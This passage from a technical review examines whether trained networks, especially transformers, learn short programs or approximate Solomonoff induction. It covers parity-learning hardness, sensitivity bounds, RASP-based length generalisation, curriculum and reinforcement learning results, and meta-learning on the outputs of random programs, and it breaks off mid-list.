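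Such rules can combine to produce an answer. For 47 + 38, one neuron might respond when the answer is in the eighties and raise the scores of all numbers from 80 to 89. Another might respond to the final digits 7 and 8 and raise the scores of all numbers ending in 5. Only 85 has its score raised by both. Nikankin and colleagues attribute most of the models' accuracy on these problems to combinations of such rules, which were already the main source of accuracy early in training.

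A bag of heuristics generalises to new pairs of numbers if its rules cover them, so it isn't a lookup table. But unlike the method children learn at school, it has no loop that would carry on to longer numbers, and extending it to a wider range requires more rules. It still counts as a program by the loose definition above, because it combines simple pieces that each use a few inputs. Evidence of this kind therefore counts against the hypothesis only if the hypothesis specifies short programs, or at least programs that reuse their parts heavily.

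Kumar and colleagues (2025) questioned whether gradient descent finds well-organised solutions even when it gets the outputs right. They studied small networks that draw a picture by computing the colour of each point from its coordinates. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the others by gradient descent to draw the same pictures.

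The two kinds of network drew nearly identical pictures but had very different internals. In the Picbreeder network for a skull, changing one weight could open and close the mouth while leaving the rest of the face intact. Similar changes in the trained network distorted the picture in ways that made little sense. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internals a "fractured entangled representation" because they split one concept into unconnected pieces and mix unrelated concepts together. They suspect that large models have the same defect, but they directly compared only small networks that each draw a single image.

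Their experiment is a concrete case of one function with two programs, which the sampling experiments could not have told apart.

### Is unreadable the same as unstructured?

Supporters of the program-synthesis hypothesis reply that a network may look messy only because of how researchers study it. Their favourite example is a study by Jonas and Kording (2017), who applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor running old video games. For instance, they disabled transistors one at a time and noted which games stopped working. They learned little about how the chip works, although it certainly runs programs. A single transistor may help to keep the score, draw a character and play a sound, so individual transistors are the wrong level at which to describe the chip.

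Other trained networks might also contain programs, written in an instruction set that nobody has decoded. On this view, the modular-addition network is unusual only in being easy to read, because its task was narrow, its architecture was small and its weight decay was strong.

The reply is right that failing to find a program isn't evidence that none exists. On its own, however, it makes the hypothesis unfalsifiable. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so there is no general way to prove that a large network has no equivalent short program, and someone can always attribute a failed search to the wrong tools.

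More specific versions could fail. Three kinds of result would count heavily against them:

- Researchers could take networks that Tracr has compiled from known programs, scramble them so that no neuron has a clear meaning, and see whether their methods recover the programs. If a method reliably found short programs in such networks but not in trained ones, its failure on trained networks would be real evidence of absence.
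- A list of heuristics could account for a model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. If removing one rule damaged exactly the answers that it was supposed to support, and the full list predicted which new problems the model would get wrong, there would be little left for a hidden general algorithm to explain.
- The shortest accurate description that researchers can find might keep growing as they cover more inputs. The description of a short general program should stop growing once it includes the program, whereas a collection of special cases needs further entries.

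The work on arithmetic is a partial example of the second kind of result. It refutes the claim that the models studied add numbers with a short general algorithm. But it covers only one skill in a few models, so it doesn't refute the claim that networks often learn short programs.

### Hänni's objection

Kaarel Hänni argues in *some afaik-open problems relating to bridging parametrized bayes with sth like solomonoff* that conditioning random weights on data, as a Bayesian learner does, and training them by gradient descent are usually completely different learning algorithms, because gradient descent moves in small steps and can reach only what lies along its path. If he is right, we would learn little about trained networks from a proof that the Bayesian learner resembles Solomonoff induction, such as the one Bushnaq hopes for.

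Hänni made the same objection to Bushnaq in *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, a published discussion between them and Dmitry Vaintrob. One of his examples is the wheel, a simple idea that people can arrive at by thinking. Evolution, which like gradient descent proceeds by small local changes, struggles to produce it. Another example is parity over an unknown subset of the inputs, which neural networks struggle to learn even though finding the subset is an easy problem in linear algebra.

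Bushnaq answered that small steps can add up to a search that doesn't look local. Someone designing a car might first work on an easier problem, such as making wheels turn without an engine, and then return to the car from a better starting point. What a learner already knows affects which problem it takes up next, and the learner can also get better at choosing problems. This is a reasonable account of how a person or an AI agent might invent something, but it explains less about ordinary training on a fixed body of text, where the network does not choose its next problem.

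Bushnaq largely agreed with his critics on the narrower point. Vaintrob argued that what gradient descent can find matters even more than a solution's volume. He thinks that at each stage a network moves towards the most efficient solution that is a small modification of its current one, so a solution is learnable only if a chain of such modifications connects it to a typical starting point. He believes that the solution with the most volume is not learnable in any interesting real case, and he expects learned solutions to be more modular than the optimal ones. Bushnaq accepted that what gradient descent can find matters a great deal and described his slides as a simplified first account.

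Mingard and colleagues reached a different answer, finding that gradient descent and Bayesian sampling agreed closely on real data. But Hänni also doubts the Bayesian side. By his calculations, which he calls loosely worked out, an infinitely wide network of this kind learns Boolean functions by fitting a weighted sum of fixed patterns. That resembles fitting a polynomial more than searching for a circuit, and he speculates that it generalises poorly because it cannot learn intermediate variables. Mingard and colleagues used a Gaussian process that describes networks in exactly this infinite-width limit. If Hänni is right, their result shows that gradient descent and a Bayesian learner agree on tasks where neither needs to find a program with several steps.

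Hänni says he lacks good evidence for or against the view that Bayesian networks generalise badly in general. He thinks the success of gradient descent provides little evidence because it differs so much from Bayesian learning. Practical approximations to Bayesian learning may not help either. A common one adds noise to gradient descent and should sample from the right distribution if it runs for long enough, but Hänni suspects that in a network of practical size it would settle near one good solution and not leave it in any feasible time. It would then behave more like gradient descent than like ideal Bayesian learning.

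Another answer is that both methods depend on the parameter-function map. The training loss depends on the weights only through the function the network computes, and the usual losses are simple and convex in the network's outputs. So the map, which determines the volumes, should also be the main reason some functions are easier to learn than others. This is a reason to expect some relation between a function's volume and how easily gradient descent finds it, but not a close one. Even if many weight settings compute a function, gradient descent can find it only if a downhill route leads to one of them, and the map could give a function an enormous region of weight space that almost no such route reaches.

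## Which programs can a transformer represent but not learn?

Hidden parity is the standard example of a function that a network can represent easily but that is hard to learn by gradient descent. Each input is a string of 50 random bits, and the label is the parity of three of them, whose positions are not given to the learner. A small transformer can compute the label for any choice of three positions, because it only has to attend to those positions and combine their bits.

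There are 19,600 ways to choose three bits from 50. A wrong choice agrees with a random labelled example half the time, so it fits 20 examples with probability 2⁻²⁰. On average, about 0.02 wrong choices fit all 20. A program that tests every choice against those examples needs at most 392,000 checks, which take a computer well under a second.

### Why the gradient carries almost no signal

Suppose the label is the parity of bits 1, 2 and 3. A guess that uses bits 1, 2 and 4 has two of the three bits right, but it matches the label only when bits 3 and 4 are equal, which happens half the time. A guess that uses three wrong bits would also match half the time, so a learner that measures only how often its guesses are right can't tell when it is close.

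Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, turned this into a bound on the gradient. If we write labels as +1 and −1, any two different parities are uncorrelated on random inputs. For a given weight, let g(x) be the rate at which the network's output changes with that weight. With a squared-error loss, the only part of the gradient that depends on the hidden bits is the average of h(x)g(x), where h is the target parity. But no function can correlate strongly with many uncorrelated functions at once:

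$$\sum_{h \in H} \big(\mathbb{E}_x[h(x)\,g(x)]\big)^2 \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_x[g(x)^2]$$

Here H is the set of candidates. Averaging over the candidates and adding up over all the weights gives

$$\text{variance of the gradient across targets} \;\le\; \frac{G^2}{|H|}$$

where G² is a bound on the total of the right-hand sides. For three hidden bits out of 50, the informative part of the gradient has a typical size of at most G/140. If any subset of the 50 bits could be the hidden one, the limit is about G/34,000,000. A batch of B examples estimates the gradient with a random error of roughly G/√B, so the informative part is hard to detect until the batch has about as many examples as there are candidates.

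The bound applies to every architecture, and a similar argument covers common classification losses. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained a network with one hidden layer on parities of randomly chosen subsets. Accuracy fell as the inputs got longer, and at around 30 bits the network did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

### The statistical-query bound

A statistical-query learner, which Michael Kearns defined in the 1990s, never receives individual examples. It asks for the average value of some function of the input and label, where the function stays between −1 and 1, and gets an answer that may be off by up to a tolerance τ. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, explain what this implies for k hidden bits out of n. By the inequality above, each query has a noticeable correlation with at most 1/τ² of the candidates. A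 learner that finds the hidden bits with T queries must therefore satisfy

$$\frac{T}{\tau^2} \;\ge\; \Omega(n^k)$$

where Ω(nᵏ) means at least some constant times nᵏ when k is fixed. The table compares this cost with the number of examples that would identify the hidden bits.

| Hidden bits out of 50 | Candidates | Examples that leave fewer than 0.02 wrong candidates on average | Minimum queries at a tolerance of 0.1 |
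|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19,600 | 20 | 196 |
| 5 | 2.1 million | 27 | 21,000 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 39 | 100 million |
| 25 | 126 trillion | 53 | 1.3 trillion |

The bound applies only when the inputs are uniformly random, the hidden set is unknown in advance, and the learner works only from approximate averages. The first condition is needed because in other data, individual hidden bits may correlate with the label. Gradient descent meets the last condition when noise or rounding limits the accuracy of its gradients.

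Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, avoids this difficulty. Each example is an equation modulo 2 in 50 unknowns, one for each bit that might be in the hidden set. About 60 random examples almost always determine the unknowns, however many bits the set contains, and the calculation takes a fraction of a second. But a few wrong labels break the method. Barak and colleagues note that sparse parity with even a little label noise is believed to be hard for every algorithm, and cryptographers have based encryption schemes on that belief.

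### How networks solve small cases

Gradient descent can learn small hidden parities. Barak and colleagues tested inputs of 10, 20 and 30 bits with two, three or four hidden bits, using fifteen network designs and batches of between 1 and 1,024 examples. For every combination, at least 5 of 25 runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps at one or more of the four learning rates tried. A simplified transformer reached this success rate only with batches of 16 or more. With n input bits and k hidden bits, the number of steps grew roughly as n to a power proportional to k, which is fairly close to the statistical-query limit.

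In most of these runs, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell suddenly. The evidence is against this being a random search that finally got lucky, even though it looks like one. A random search is most likely to succeed at the very beginning, yet none of a million runs finished early. How long a run took depended mainly on its starting weights and hardly at all on which examples it received.

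The networks were making progress that the error did not show. In the simplest case that Barak and colleagues analyse, a single ReLU neuron starts with all its weights equal to 1. The gradient for weight i depends on the label multiplied by bit i. If bit i is one of the k hidden bits, the multiplication cancels it and leaves a parity of k − 1 bits. Otherwise, it produces a parity of k + 1 bits. The neuron is active when more inputs are +1 than −1, and this condition correlates more strongly with the smaller parity.

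With two hidden bits out of 51, the gradient has a size of about 0.056 for the hidden bits and 0.0011 for the others. With four hidden bits, the sizes are 0.0011 and 0.00007, and it takes several hundred thousand examples to distinguish the difference from sampling noise. Training amplifies the difference over many steps until the hidden bits dominate. Although gradient descent does not test candidates one by one, it faces a similar difficulty, because the initial signal shrinks as the number of candidates grows.

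### A network built to learn whatever is learnable

Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that gradient descent can match any efficient learning algorithm if we choose the network and its starting weights for that purpose. If some algorithm learns a family of functions from polynomially many examples in polynomial time, then some network of polynomial size learns the same family to almost the same accuracy when we train it on one example at a time. Constructing its starting weights takes polynomial time and doesn't require knowing which function in the family is the target.

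The network works as a computer, with part of it serving as memory. It is designed so that each gradient step writes the required values to that memory, and training therefore carries out the chosen algorithm, which for hidden parity could be Gaussian elimination. Abbe and Sandon also describe a network that works for every learning problem solvable within a fixed polynomial limit on time and examples, and the construction tolerates a small amount of noise in the weights.

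Learning parities by Gaussian elimination depends on receiving the examples separately. When each training step instead uses the exact average gradient over all inputs plus a little noise, no network of polynomial size learns parities over n-bit inputs once n is large enough. This holds for up to 2^(n/10) steps, or about 10³⁰ for 1,000 bits, and for noise with a variance as small as 2^(−n/10). Averaging removes the details of individual examples that Gaussian elimination uses.

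The theorem implies that gradient descent can carry out program search in some cases, since a network of this kind could run a time-limited one. It does not show that an ordinary transformer does so, because in the construction a designer puts the learning algorithm into the starting weights, whereas ordinary training starts from random ones.

### Functions that depend on every bit

The parity of all 50 bits involves no hidden choice of bits, so the statistical-query bound does not apply. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) points out that it is nonetheless no easier to learn with gradient methods in practice than parities of fewer bits. Any explanation of this difficulty has to refer to a particular kind of network, because a designer could always build a single known function into the starting weights.

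*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) traces the difficulty for transformers to average sensitivity, which is the average number of bits in a random input that would each change the output if flipped. This is n times the sensitivity used in the experiments on random weights, where n is the number of input bits. For 101 bits, average sensitivity is 101 for parity, about 8 for majority (whether most bits are 1) and 1 for a function that copies the first bit.

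Attention mostly computes averages, so flipping one bit out of n usually changes an average by only about 1/n. To compute parity, the network has to magnify that change until it reverses the answer. Layer normalisation can do this because it divides a vector by the spread of its entries, which greatly magnifies changes when the spread is very small. But it also magnifies errors in the weights, and longer inputs need more magnification.

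Hahn and Rofin prove a limit on how stable such a network can be. Let S(ρ, n) be the average squared change in the output on random n-bit inputs when we move the weights a distance ρ in a random direction. For a transformer with ℓ layers, vectors of length d > 12ℓ, and outputs of +1 or −1,

$$\lim_{\rho\to 0}\ \liminf_{n\to\infty}\ S(\rho,n)\;\ge\;\liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac{\text{average sensitivity}}{n}\;-\;\ell\, e^{-\Omega(d)}$$

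The last term is tiny for long vectors. For parity, the right-hand side is then close to 1, the same change as if the altered network answered 0 to every input. Even an arbitrarily small change to the weights therefore ruins the answers once the inputs are long enough. For majority and for copying the first bit, the bound is zero, so it does not imply this fragility.

The weights that compute parity sit at a sharp, isolated minimum of the loss. This is why randomly drawn transformers have low sensitivity, because highly sensitive functions fill very little of the weight space. It also explains why a transformer that has learned parity on short strings tends to fail on longer ones, since even a tiny error in the weights changes the output once the string is long enough.

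To test the prediction, Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on four functions at lengths from 4 to 30, with ten random starts for each function and length. For parity, the steepness around the solution rose steadily with length. For the other three functions (majority, the first bit and the mean of the bits), it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit parity, the steepness jumped when the loss fell to zero.

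They also trained transformers on part of the truth table of random ten-bit functions. The networks filled in the rest with functions that were less sensitive than the targets and had flatter minima. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites Vasudeva and colleagues, who found a similar association between low sensitivity and flat minima for non-Boolean functions.

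The theorem describes the loss surface, not the path training takes across it, and it applies in the limit of very long inputs. It covers only transformers in which every position can attend to later ones, which language models don't allow. Still, transformers with random weights are biased against parity even though it has a short program, and the theorem suggests why this bias also makes parity hard to learn.

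### Shortcuts in place of step-by-step programs

Transformers often learn to imitate a finite automaton without running through its states. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) shows that a transformer with far fewer than T layers can usually reproduce T steps of an automaton in a single pass, and that for some automata the number of layers does not depend on T. The proof uses Krohn–Rhodes theory, which breaks an automaton down into simpler ones. In the paper's experiments, transformers learned these shortcuts through gradient-based training.

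The counting method for parity is a shortcut of this kind. In principle it agrees with the step-by-step loop on every string, but a trained version may agree only on strings no longer than those in training. If a feed-forward layer has learned which totals up to 40 are even, nothing in the training data determines its answer for 41. The loop has no such limit, because each step uses the same two states and the same rule.

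A search that preferred short programs would choose the loop. A transformer has fixed depth, so it cannot run the loop over a long string in a single pass, and training can only find some other solution that fits the data. That solution may still be an algorithm, but an algorithm's length in an ordinary programming language is a poor guide to whether a transformer will learn it.

### Which programs carry over to longer inputs

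Programs in a language suited to transformers may be a better guide to what transformers can learn. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* proposes that a transformer trained on short inputs will probably succeed on longer ones if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. RASP-L is the restricted version of RASP mentioned earlier, limited to operations that transformers seem to learn easily. The proposed simplicity bias is measured by program length in RASP-L.

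*Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) summarises the results of testing the prediction. Transformers generalised to longer inputs on counting, finding the most common token, sorting, and copying sequences without repeated tokens, all of which have RASP-L programs. They did not generalise on addition, parity, or copying sequences with repeated tokens, which have no known RASP-L program.

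A simpler program can solve the copying task in which no letter repeats. To copy C, A, T, a model can look up the letter it has just written and output the one that follows it in the original. This rule doesn't work for B, A, N, A, N, A. The letter A occurs three times, so a model has to keep track of its place to know what comes next.

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* also uses the conjecture to change how parity and addition are presented, and reports the first strong length generalisation on these tasks by transformers trained from scratch. It also gives an example where the RASP-L conjecture makes the right prediction and an older rule, which favours the lowest-degree polynomial that fits the data, makes the wrong one. Low degree is closely related to low sensitivity, so sensitivity alone is unlikely to explain everything that transformers learn.

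*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) is more sceptical of arguments from RASP. A small transformer might find a short program by chance, but a large one with random weights starts with a chaotic mixture of many computations. Training would then not be guaranteed to find a short program, even if one exists.

A later version of the idea replaces RASP-L with C-RASP, a language introduced by Yang and Chiang in 2024 whose programs count tokens and compare the counts. To check that brackets balance, for example, a program counts the opening and closing brackets up to each position. The string is balanced if the closing count never exceeds the opening count and the two are equal at the end. No C-RASP program can compute parity, because the language cannot take remainders.

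*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves that an idealised learner will generalise to longer inputs on tasks that the language C-RASP can express. In this idealisation, transformers trained on longer and longer inputs settle on a single algorithm, so the theorem does not cover gradient descent. Which tasks qualify also depends on how the model encodes positions. According to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), basic C-RASP applies to transformers that receive no information about position, while a version with extra operations on positions applies to those that add a separate vector for each position.

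*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive account its authors know of, but its guarantees do not explain why transformers often generalise after training on quite short inputs. No algorithm can work out, for every C-RASP program, how long the training inputs must be to guarantee success on all longer ones. The required length is computable for a restricted version with finite precision, but it can be exponential.

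Other architectures have different limits. Hahn and Rofin cite a 2020 study by Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal in which recurrent networks easily learned parity and generalized it to longer strings. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022) compared architectures on tasks from several levels of the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks problems by the memory they require. The lowest level needs only a finite automaton, the next needs a stack, and higher levels need a tape. The architectures fell into a similar ranking, and networks with an added stack or tape could solve tasks from higher levels. The paper qualifies this ranking because its experiments tested inputs only up to a maximum length and did not extract the automata the networks had learned.

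### Supervised intermediate steps

Showing a learner the intermediate results can turn one very hard search into several easy ones. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues demonstrated this with pictures of straight lines. Each input contained k pictures, and the label recorded whether an odd or even number of the lines sloped a certain way. A network trained on both the label and the slope of each line did much better after 2,500 steps than a network trained on the label alone did after 20,000. The gap widened quickly as k grew, until the network trained on the label alone made no progress.

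The natural intermediate results for computing a string's parity are its running parities. Each depends on only two bits, the previous running parity and the next bit of the string, so its sensitivity stays constant however long the string is. Hahn and Rofin found that the loss surface was much less steep with these intermediate results, even for strings of around 300 bits.

*Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) analyses hidden parity in a one-layer transformer that writes out its intermediate steps as a tree. With eight hidden bits, the transformer first writes the parities of four pairs, then combines these into two results, and finally into one. There are about 537 million ways to choose eight bits from 50 but only 1,225 possible pairs, so each pair is far easier to identify than all eight bits at once.

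How fast the model learns depends on the feedback:

- With a reward for every correct step, the proof needs only one gradient update for the whole chain.
- With correct answers to imitate, but the model's own earlier steps as context, it needs one update per level, which is three for eight bits. Later steps cannot learn much until the earlier ones are right.
- With a reward only for the final answer, the gradient again carries very little information about which bits matter.

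In the first two results, the transformer gets a lot of help from intermediate labels, which reveal most of the program's structure, and from a built-in mask, which makes each step attend only to the level below it.

### Rewards for the final answer

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts and makes the rewarded ones more likely. Rewarding only the final answer can be enough if earlier training has made the right procedure fairly likely. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, trained transformers on the parity of 50 bits. A quarter of the training texts included all the running parities, and the rest gave only the final answer. After about ten million examples of ordinary next-token training, the model still did no better than guessing when it always wrote its most probable token. A short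 period of reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy to 100%, and its responses grew from 1 token to 50.

The model had learned the long procedure before the reinforcement learning started, but did not use it by default. Let p be the fraction of worked examples. The first running parity in a worked example is the first bit. A short answer is the parity of all 50 bits, which the model cannot predict and which equals the first bit half the time. After the model has written a token equal to the first bit, the long format therefore has weight p and the short format has weight (1 − p)/2. The model continues only if p > (1 − p)/2, which means p > 1/3. Tsilivis and colleagues observed this threshold in their experiments and proved it for a simplified linear model.

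Rewards then make long responses more common. Long responses are always right and short guesses are right half the time, so if training keeps only the correct responses, the odds of a long response double in each round. With p = 0.25, one round raises the proportion of long responses to 40%, which is above the threshold. With p = 0.01, passing the threshold takes six rounds. The theorem for the simplified model requires that the proportion of worked examples not shrink exponentially as the input gets longer.

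So in this experiment, reinforcement learning made the model use a program that next-token training had already taught it. Starting reinforcement learning too early could fail, because the model had not yet learned the long procedure well enough. On inputs of 11 or 12 bits, next-token training eventually succeeded without reinforcement learning.

### Easy examples first

A curriculum, in which easier examples come before or alongside harder ones, can help a transformer learn such a program without showing it any intermediate steps. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) studies a task that composes k unknown functions on N items. About kN log N examples contain enough information to identify the functions, but a statistical-query learner with polynomial computing time needs N^Ω(k) examples. Adding easier versions of the task removes much of this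 difficulty, because the learner can use what it learns from each version in the next.

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. The input lists the links of two separate chains in any order, followed by a starting point on one of them, and the model has to name the end of that chain. Under standard assumptions, no transformer of fixed depth can do this in one pass for chains of every length, but a single-layer transformer can do it by writing out the points along the chain one at a time.

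The model could reach the correct answer by moving back and forth along the right chain for a very long time, and it would receive the same reward as if it had gone directly to the end. Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that training nevertheless leads a simplified one-layer transformer to take the direct route, provided that enough training examples start near the end. The learned procedure then works from any starting point, including ones farther away than any in training. If the proportion of these nearby examples shrinks towards zero, learning becomes infeasible on long chains, and the model's behaviour hardly changes even after exponentially many training steps.

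## Does a trained model search over programs as it reads its context?

When sources are simple enough for a computer to work out the exact Bayesian average over them, researchers have shown that a trained network can predict almost exactly as that average would, without changing its weights. The evidence for language models trained on text is much weaker. The main published proof that they approximate Solomonoff induction would apply equally to a predictor that had learned nothing, and the measurements against the idea are also less decisive than they look.

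### Why training on many sources leads to averaging

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 sequences. A program that prints 0101... produced 200 of them, and a fair coin produced the other 800. About 300 sequences begin with 010, made up of all 200 from the program and about 100 from the coin. The next symbol is 1 in about 250 of these. A network therefore gets the lowest log loss by giving 1 a probability of 250/300, or about 0.83, after 010.

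Bayes' rule gives the same number. The starting weights are 0.2 and 0.8. We multiply them by 1 and ⅛, the probabilities of 010 under each source, and divide by the total to get ⅔ and ⅓. The average prediction is ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × ½, or about 0.83. The network doesn't need the two sources or their weights as input, because the proportions in the training data already reflect them.

Grau-Moya and colleagues describe the general method, a form of meta-learning. The experimenter draws a source at random, draws a sequence from it, trains the network to predict each symbol, and repeats with a new source. If the data are unlimited, the network can represent the best predictor and training finds it, the network's predictions π become

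$$\pi(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_\tau p(\tau \mid x_{<t})\, p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \tau)$$

where τ stands for a source and x_{<t} for the symbols so far.

The network doesn't have to carry out this sum. Suppose each training sequence comes from a different coin, whose probability of heads is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. After h heads in n tosses, averaging over all the possible coins gives a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) that the next toss is heads, so seven heads in eight tosses give 0.8. A network that counts heads and applies this formula makes the exact Bayesian prediction without representing any particular coin. Agreement with a Bayesian average is therefore evidence about the function a network computes, but not evidence that it weighs hypotheses internally.

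The guarantee also requires unlimited data. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained each network on 64 million sequences of 256 symbols. There are more than a billion binary strings of length 30, so most random-looking openings of that length never occurred in training. The network had no frequencies to copy for those openings, so its predictions depend on how its inductive bias leads it to generalise.

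### Networks trained on the outputs of random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues applied this method to a universal machine called BrainPhoque. Its programs use seven instructions, which move along a tape, raise or lower the number in the current cell, jump to another part of the program, or print the number. They generated random programs and ran each for at most 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and 256 output symbols. A network that matched the resulting distribution perfectly would carry out Solomonoff induction within those limits.

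They trained five architectures: transformers, LSTMs, simple recurrent networks, and recurrent networks with either a stack or a tape as extra memory. They trained each in three sizes, with three random initializations per size. They also trained the same architectures on two other kinds of data, for which the results are easier to judge.

| Training data | Standard of comparison | Result on sequences of 256 symbols |
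|---|---|---|
| Variable-order Markov sources | The exact Bayesian average | The large transformer and large LSTM matched it |
| 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings | The correct answers | The large transformer did best by a clear margin |
| Random programs | An upper limit on the ideal predictor's loss | Every architecture did better than the limit |

In a variable-order Markov source, the probability of the next bit depends on the last few bits, and how many of them matter depends on what they are. For example, the source might use only the last bit if it is 1, but the last three if it is 0. A tree describes which bits to use in each case. A method called context tree weighting computes the exact Bayesian average over all trees up to a chosen depth. At the depth of 24 used here, there are more than 2 to the power of 8 million trees, yet the method updates only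 25 sets of counts for each new bit.

The large transformer's total regret matched that of context tree weighting, and the two made nearly identical predictions on the paper's example sequence. This is the clearest evidence that a transformer can learn to predict like an average over a huge class of simple programs. But the average over this class can be computed efficiently, and no efficient method is known for the class of all programs, even with a limit on their running time.

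The result on random programs is harder to interpret because nobody can compute the ideal prediction. Grau-Moya and colleagues instead removed redundant instructions from the program that printed each sequence, then used the regret bound to get an upper limit on the ideal loss from the shortened program. The networks' loss was below this limit even though they never saw the programs, which shows that they had learned real structure. However, many other programs may print the same sequence, so the ideal loss could be far below the limit, and the experiment doesn't show how close the networks came to the ideal.

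Models trained on random programs were also tested on other data. On the algorithmic tasks, Transformers were slightly more accurate than an untrained guess, and gained more than the other architectures did. On the Markov sources, LSTMs benefited most. These results suggest that random programs contain some reusable patterns.

The transformers, trained on sequences of 256 symbols, did poorly on sequences of 1,024, while LSTMs handled longer Markov sequences well. Young and Witbrock (2024), in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, suggest that the position encoding may be the cause, since the transformers weren't trained on the later positions. Even so, a predictor that stops working beyond its training length lacks the most attractive property of Solomonoff induction, a fixed limit on regret however long the text gets.

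### Training on computed data since 2024

Later work has treated the outputs of programs mainly as useful training data. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) argues that passing random input through a computer can create structure that helps with many tasks, so a model could benefit from training on the output before anyone knows which task it will face.

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, tested this on natural data. They trained two transformers from random weights, a generator that writes programs and a learner that predicts what the programs print. Each round has three steps:

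1. The generator writes a batch of programs.
2. A universal machine runs each program with a tape of random input, so one program can produce many different outputs.
3. The learner takes a training step on the outputs. The generator receives a larger reward for programs whose outputs would move the learner's weights along the line of their recent changes.

The generator's reward favours outputs that the learner has not mastered but that build on what it has been learning. Rewarding difficulty alone would have failed, because a program can make its output hard to predict by printing random bytes. A penalty also keeps the generator close to a fixed distribution that favours short programs.

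The learner's loss on text, images, speech, melodies and other natural data fell predictably as the researchers increased computation, although neither model had trained on any of this data. The researchers did use results on text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, so natural data had some indirect influence.

The comparison with a fixed distribution matters more for the theory. The loss fell much more slowly when the researchers drew programs from a fixed Solomonoff-style prior instead of a trained generator. Grau-Moya and colleagues had proved that the distribution over programs can change without losing universality in the limit. But with a realistic amount of computation, the choice of distribution makes a large difference, and simply favouring short programs was not the best option.

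*PRECOCIAL* (2026) searches for a Python program whose output prepares a transformer for a particular dataset. The search starts from a handwritten program that combines earlier kinds of synthetic data, and it scores candidates on validation data. An outside procedure carries out this search, and the transformer only learns from the result.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, trained a small transformer to run programs written in MicroPy, a simple language that can express any computation. After training on randomly generated programs, it could run human-written ones, including programs for multiplying binary numbers and for solving logic puzzles. The model receives the program in its prompt and writes out the steps of the computation. Solomonoff induction works back from the output to the programs that could have produced it, which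 is much harder.

### Where a language model's prior comes from

The training data of an ordinary language model come from people, not from a universal machine. If the model averages over possible sources of a passage, the starting weight it gives each source reflects how often similar sources occur in the training text. A famous speech may take thousands of bits to store, but a model trained on many copies of it can predict the rest from a few words. A program that nobody has used may receive almost no weight, even if it is short.

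Plain Solomonoff induction has no separate training stage for learning such weights. One could join the training documents into one long text, but their order would then affect the predictions. If the documents were in alphabetical order, for example, the predictor would learn to expect the next one to start with a later letter.

Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, proposes an average with two levels. It starts with weights H(Uᵢ) on different universal machines, each of which favours different texts. After a document x, it multiplies each machine's weight by the probability that the machine gave to x:

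$$H(U_i \mid x) \propto H(U_i)\, P_{U_i}(x)$$

Learning from a dataset updates the weights of the machines, while reading a new document updates the weights of the programs within each machine. Young proves that this method produces the same class of predictors as ordinary Solomonoff induction on a single sequence. The complexity of the source that generated the documents limits the total excess error on a dataset. If that source takes 10,000 bits to specify, the limit averages 0.01 bits per document over a million documents.

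This is a better ideal for a language model because it separates training from reading. But it is as uncomputable as the original, and Young's theorems do not show that gradient descent approximates it.

Other researchers look for Bayesian averaging inside the transformer. An attention head turns scores into weights that sum to one, much as Bayes' rule turns evidence into probabilities. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) gives assumptions under which the head's output is exactly the average that Bayes' rule would give. Even an exact average does not guarantee good predictions, because an average of 0 could mean that the value is certainly 0 or that it is equally likely to be −1 or +1, and these cases may require different predictions. Chedid also warns that existing proofs linking in-context learning with Bayesian averaging depend on particular statistical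 assumptions, so their guarantees don't automatically apply to general language models.

### What the proofs establish

Young and Witbrock hypothesise, but do not prove, that transformers approximate Solomonoff induction better than other predictors do, both during training and as they read their context. In support, they cite proofs that networks can imitate any Turing machine, and the idea that a randomly initialised network already contains useful smaller networks, which training strengthens.

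Young and Witbrock also suggest that a network could represent an average over programs if each of its weights were the average of the corresponding weights in networks that run those programs. But averaging the weights of networks does not, in general, average what they compute. For example, a tiny network that multiplies its input by a and then by b returns the input unchanged if both weights are 1, and also if both are −1. Averaging those two settings gives a = b = 0, so the network always returns 0. Young and Witbrock recognise a related difficulty, that the averaged network would have to keep track of every program's memory at once, and leave the question for future work. They also consider a more modest hypothesis, that transformers average over simpler machines such as finite automata.

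Wan and Mei make a much stronger claim in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*. Their proof turns a language model into a family of programs as follows:

1. Compress a text x with the model and arithmetic coding.
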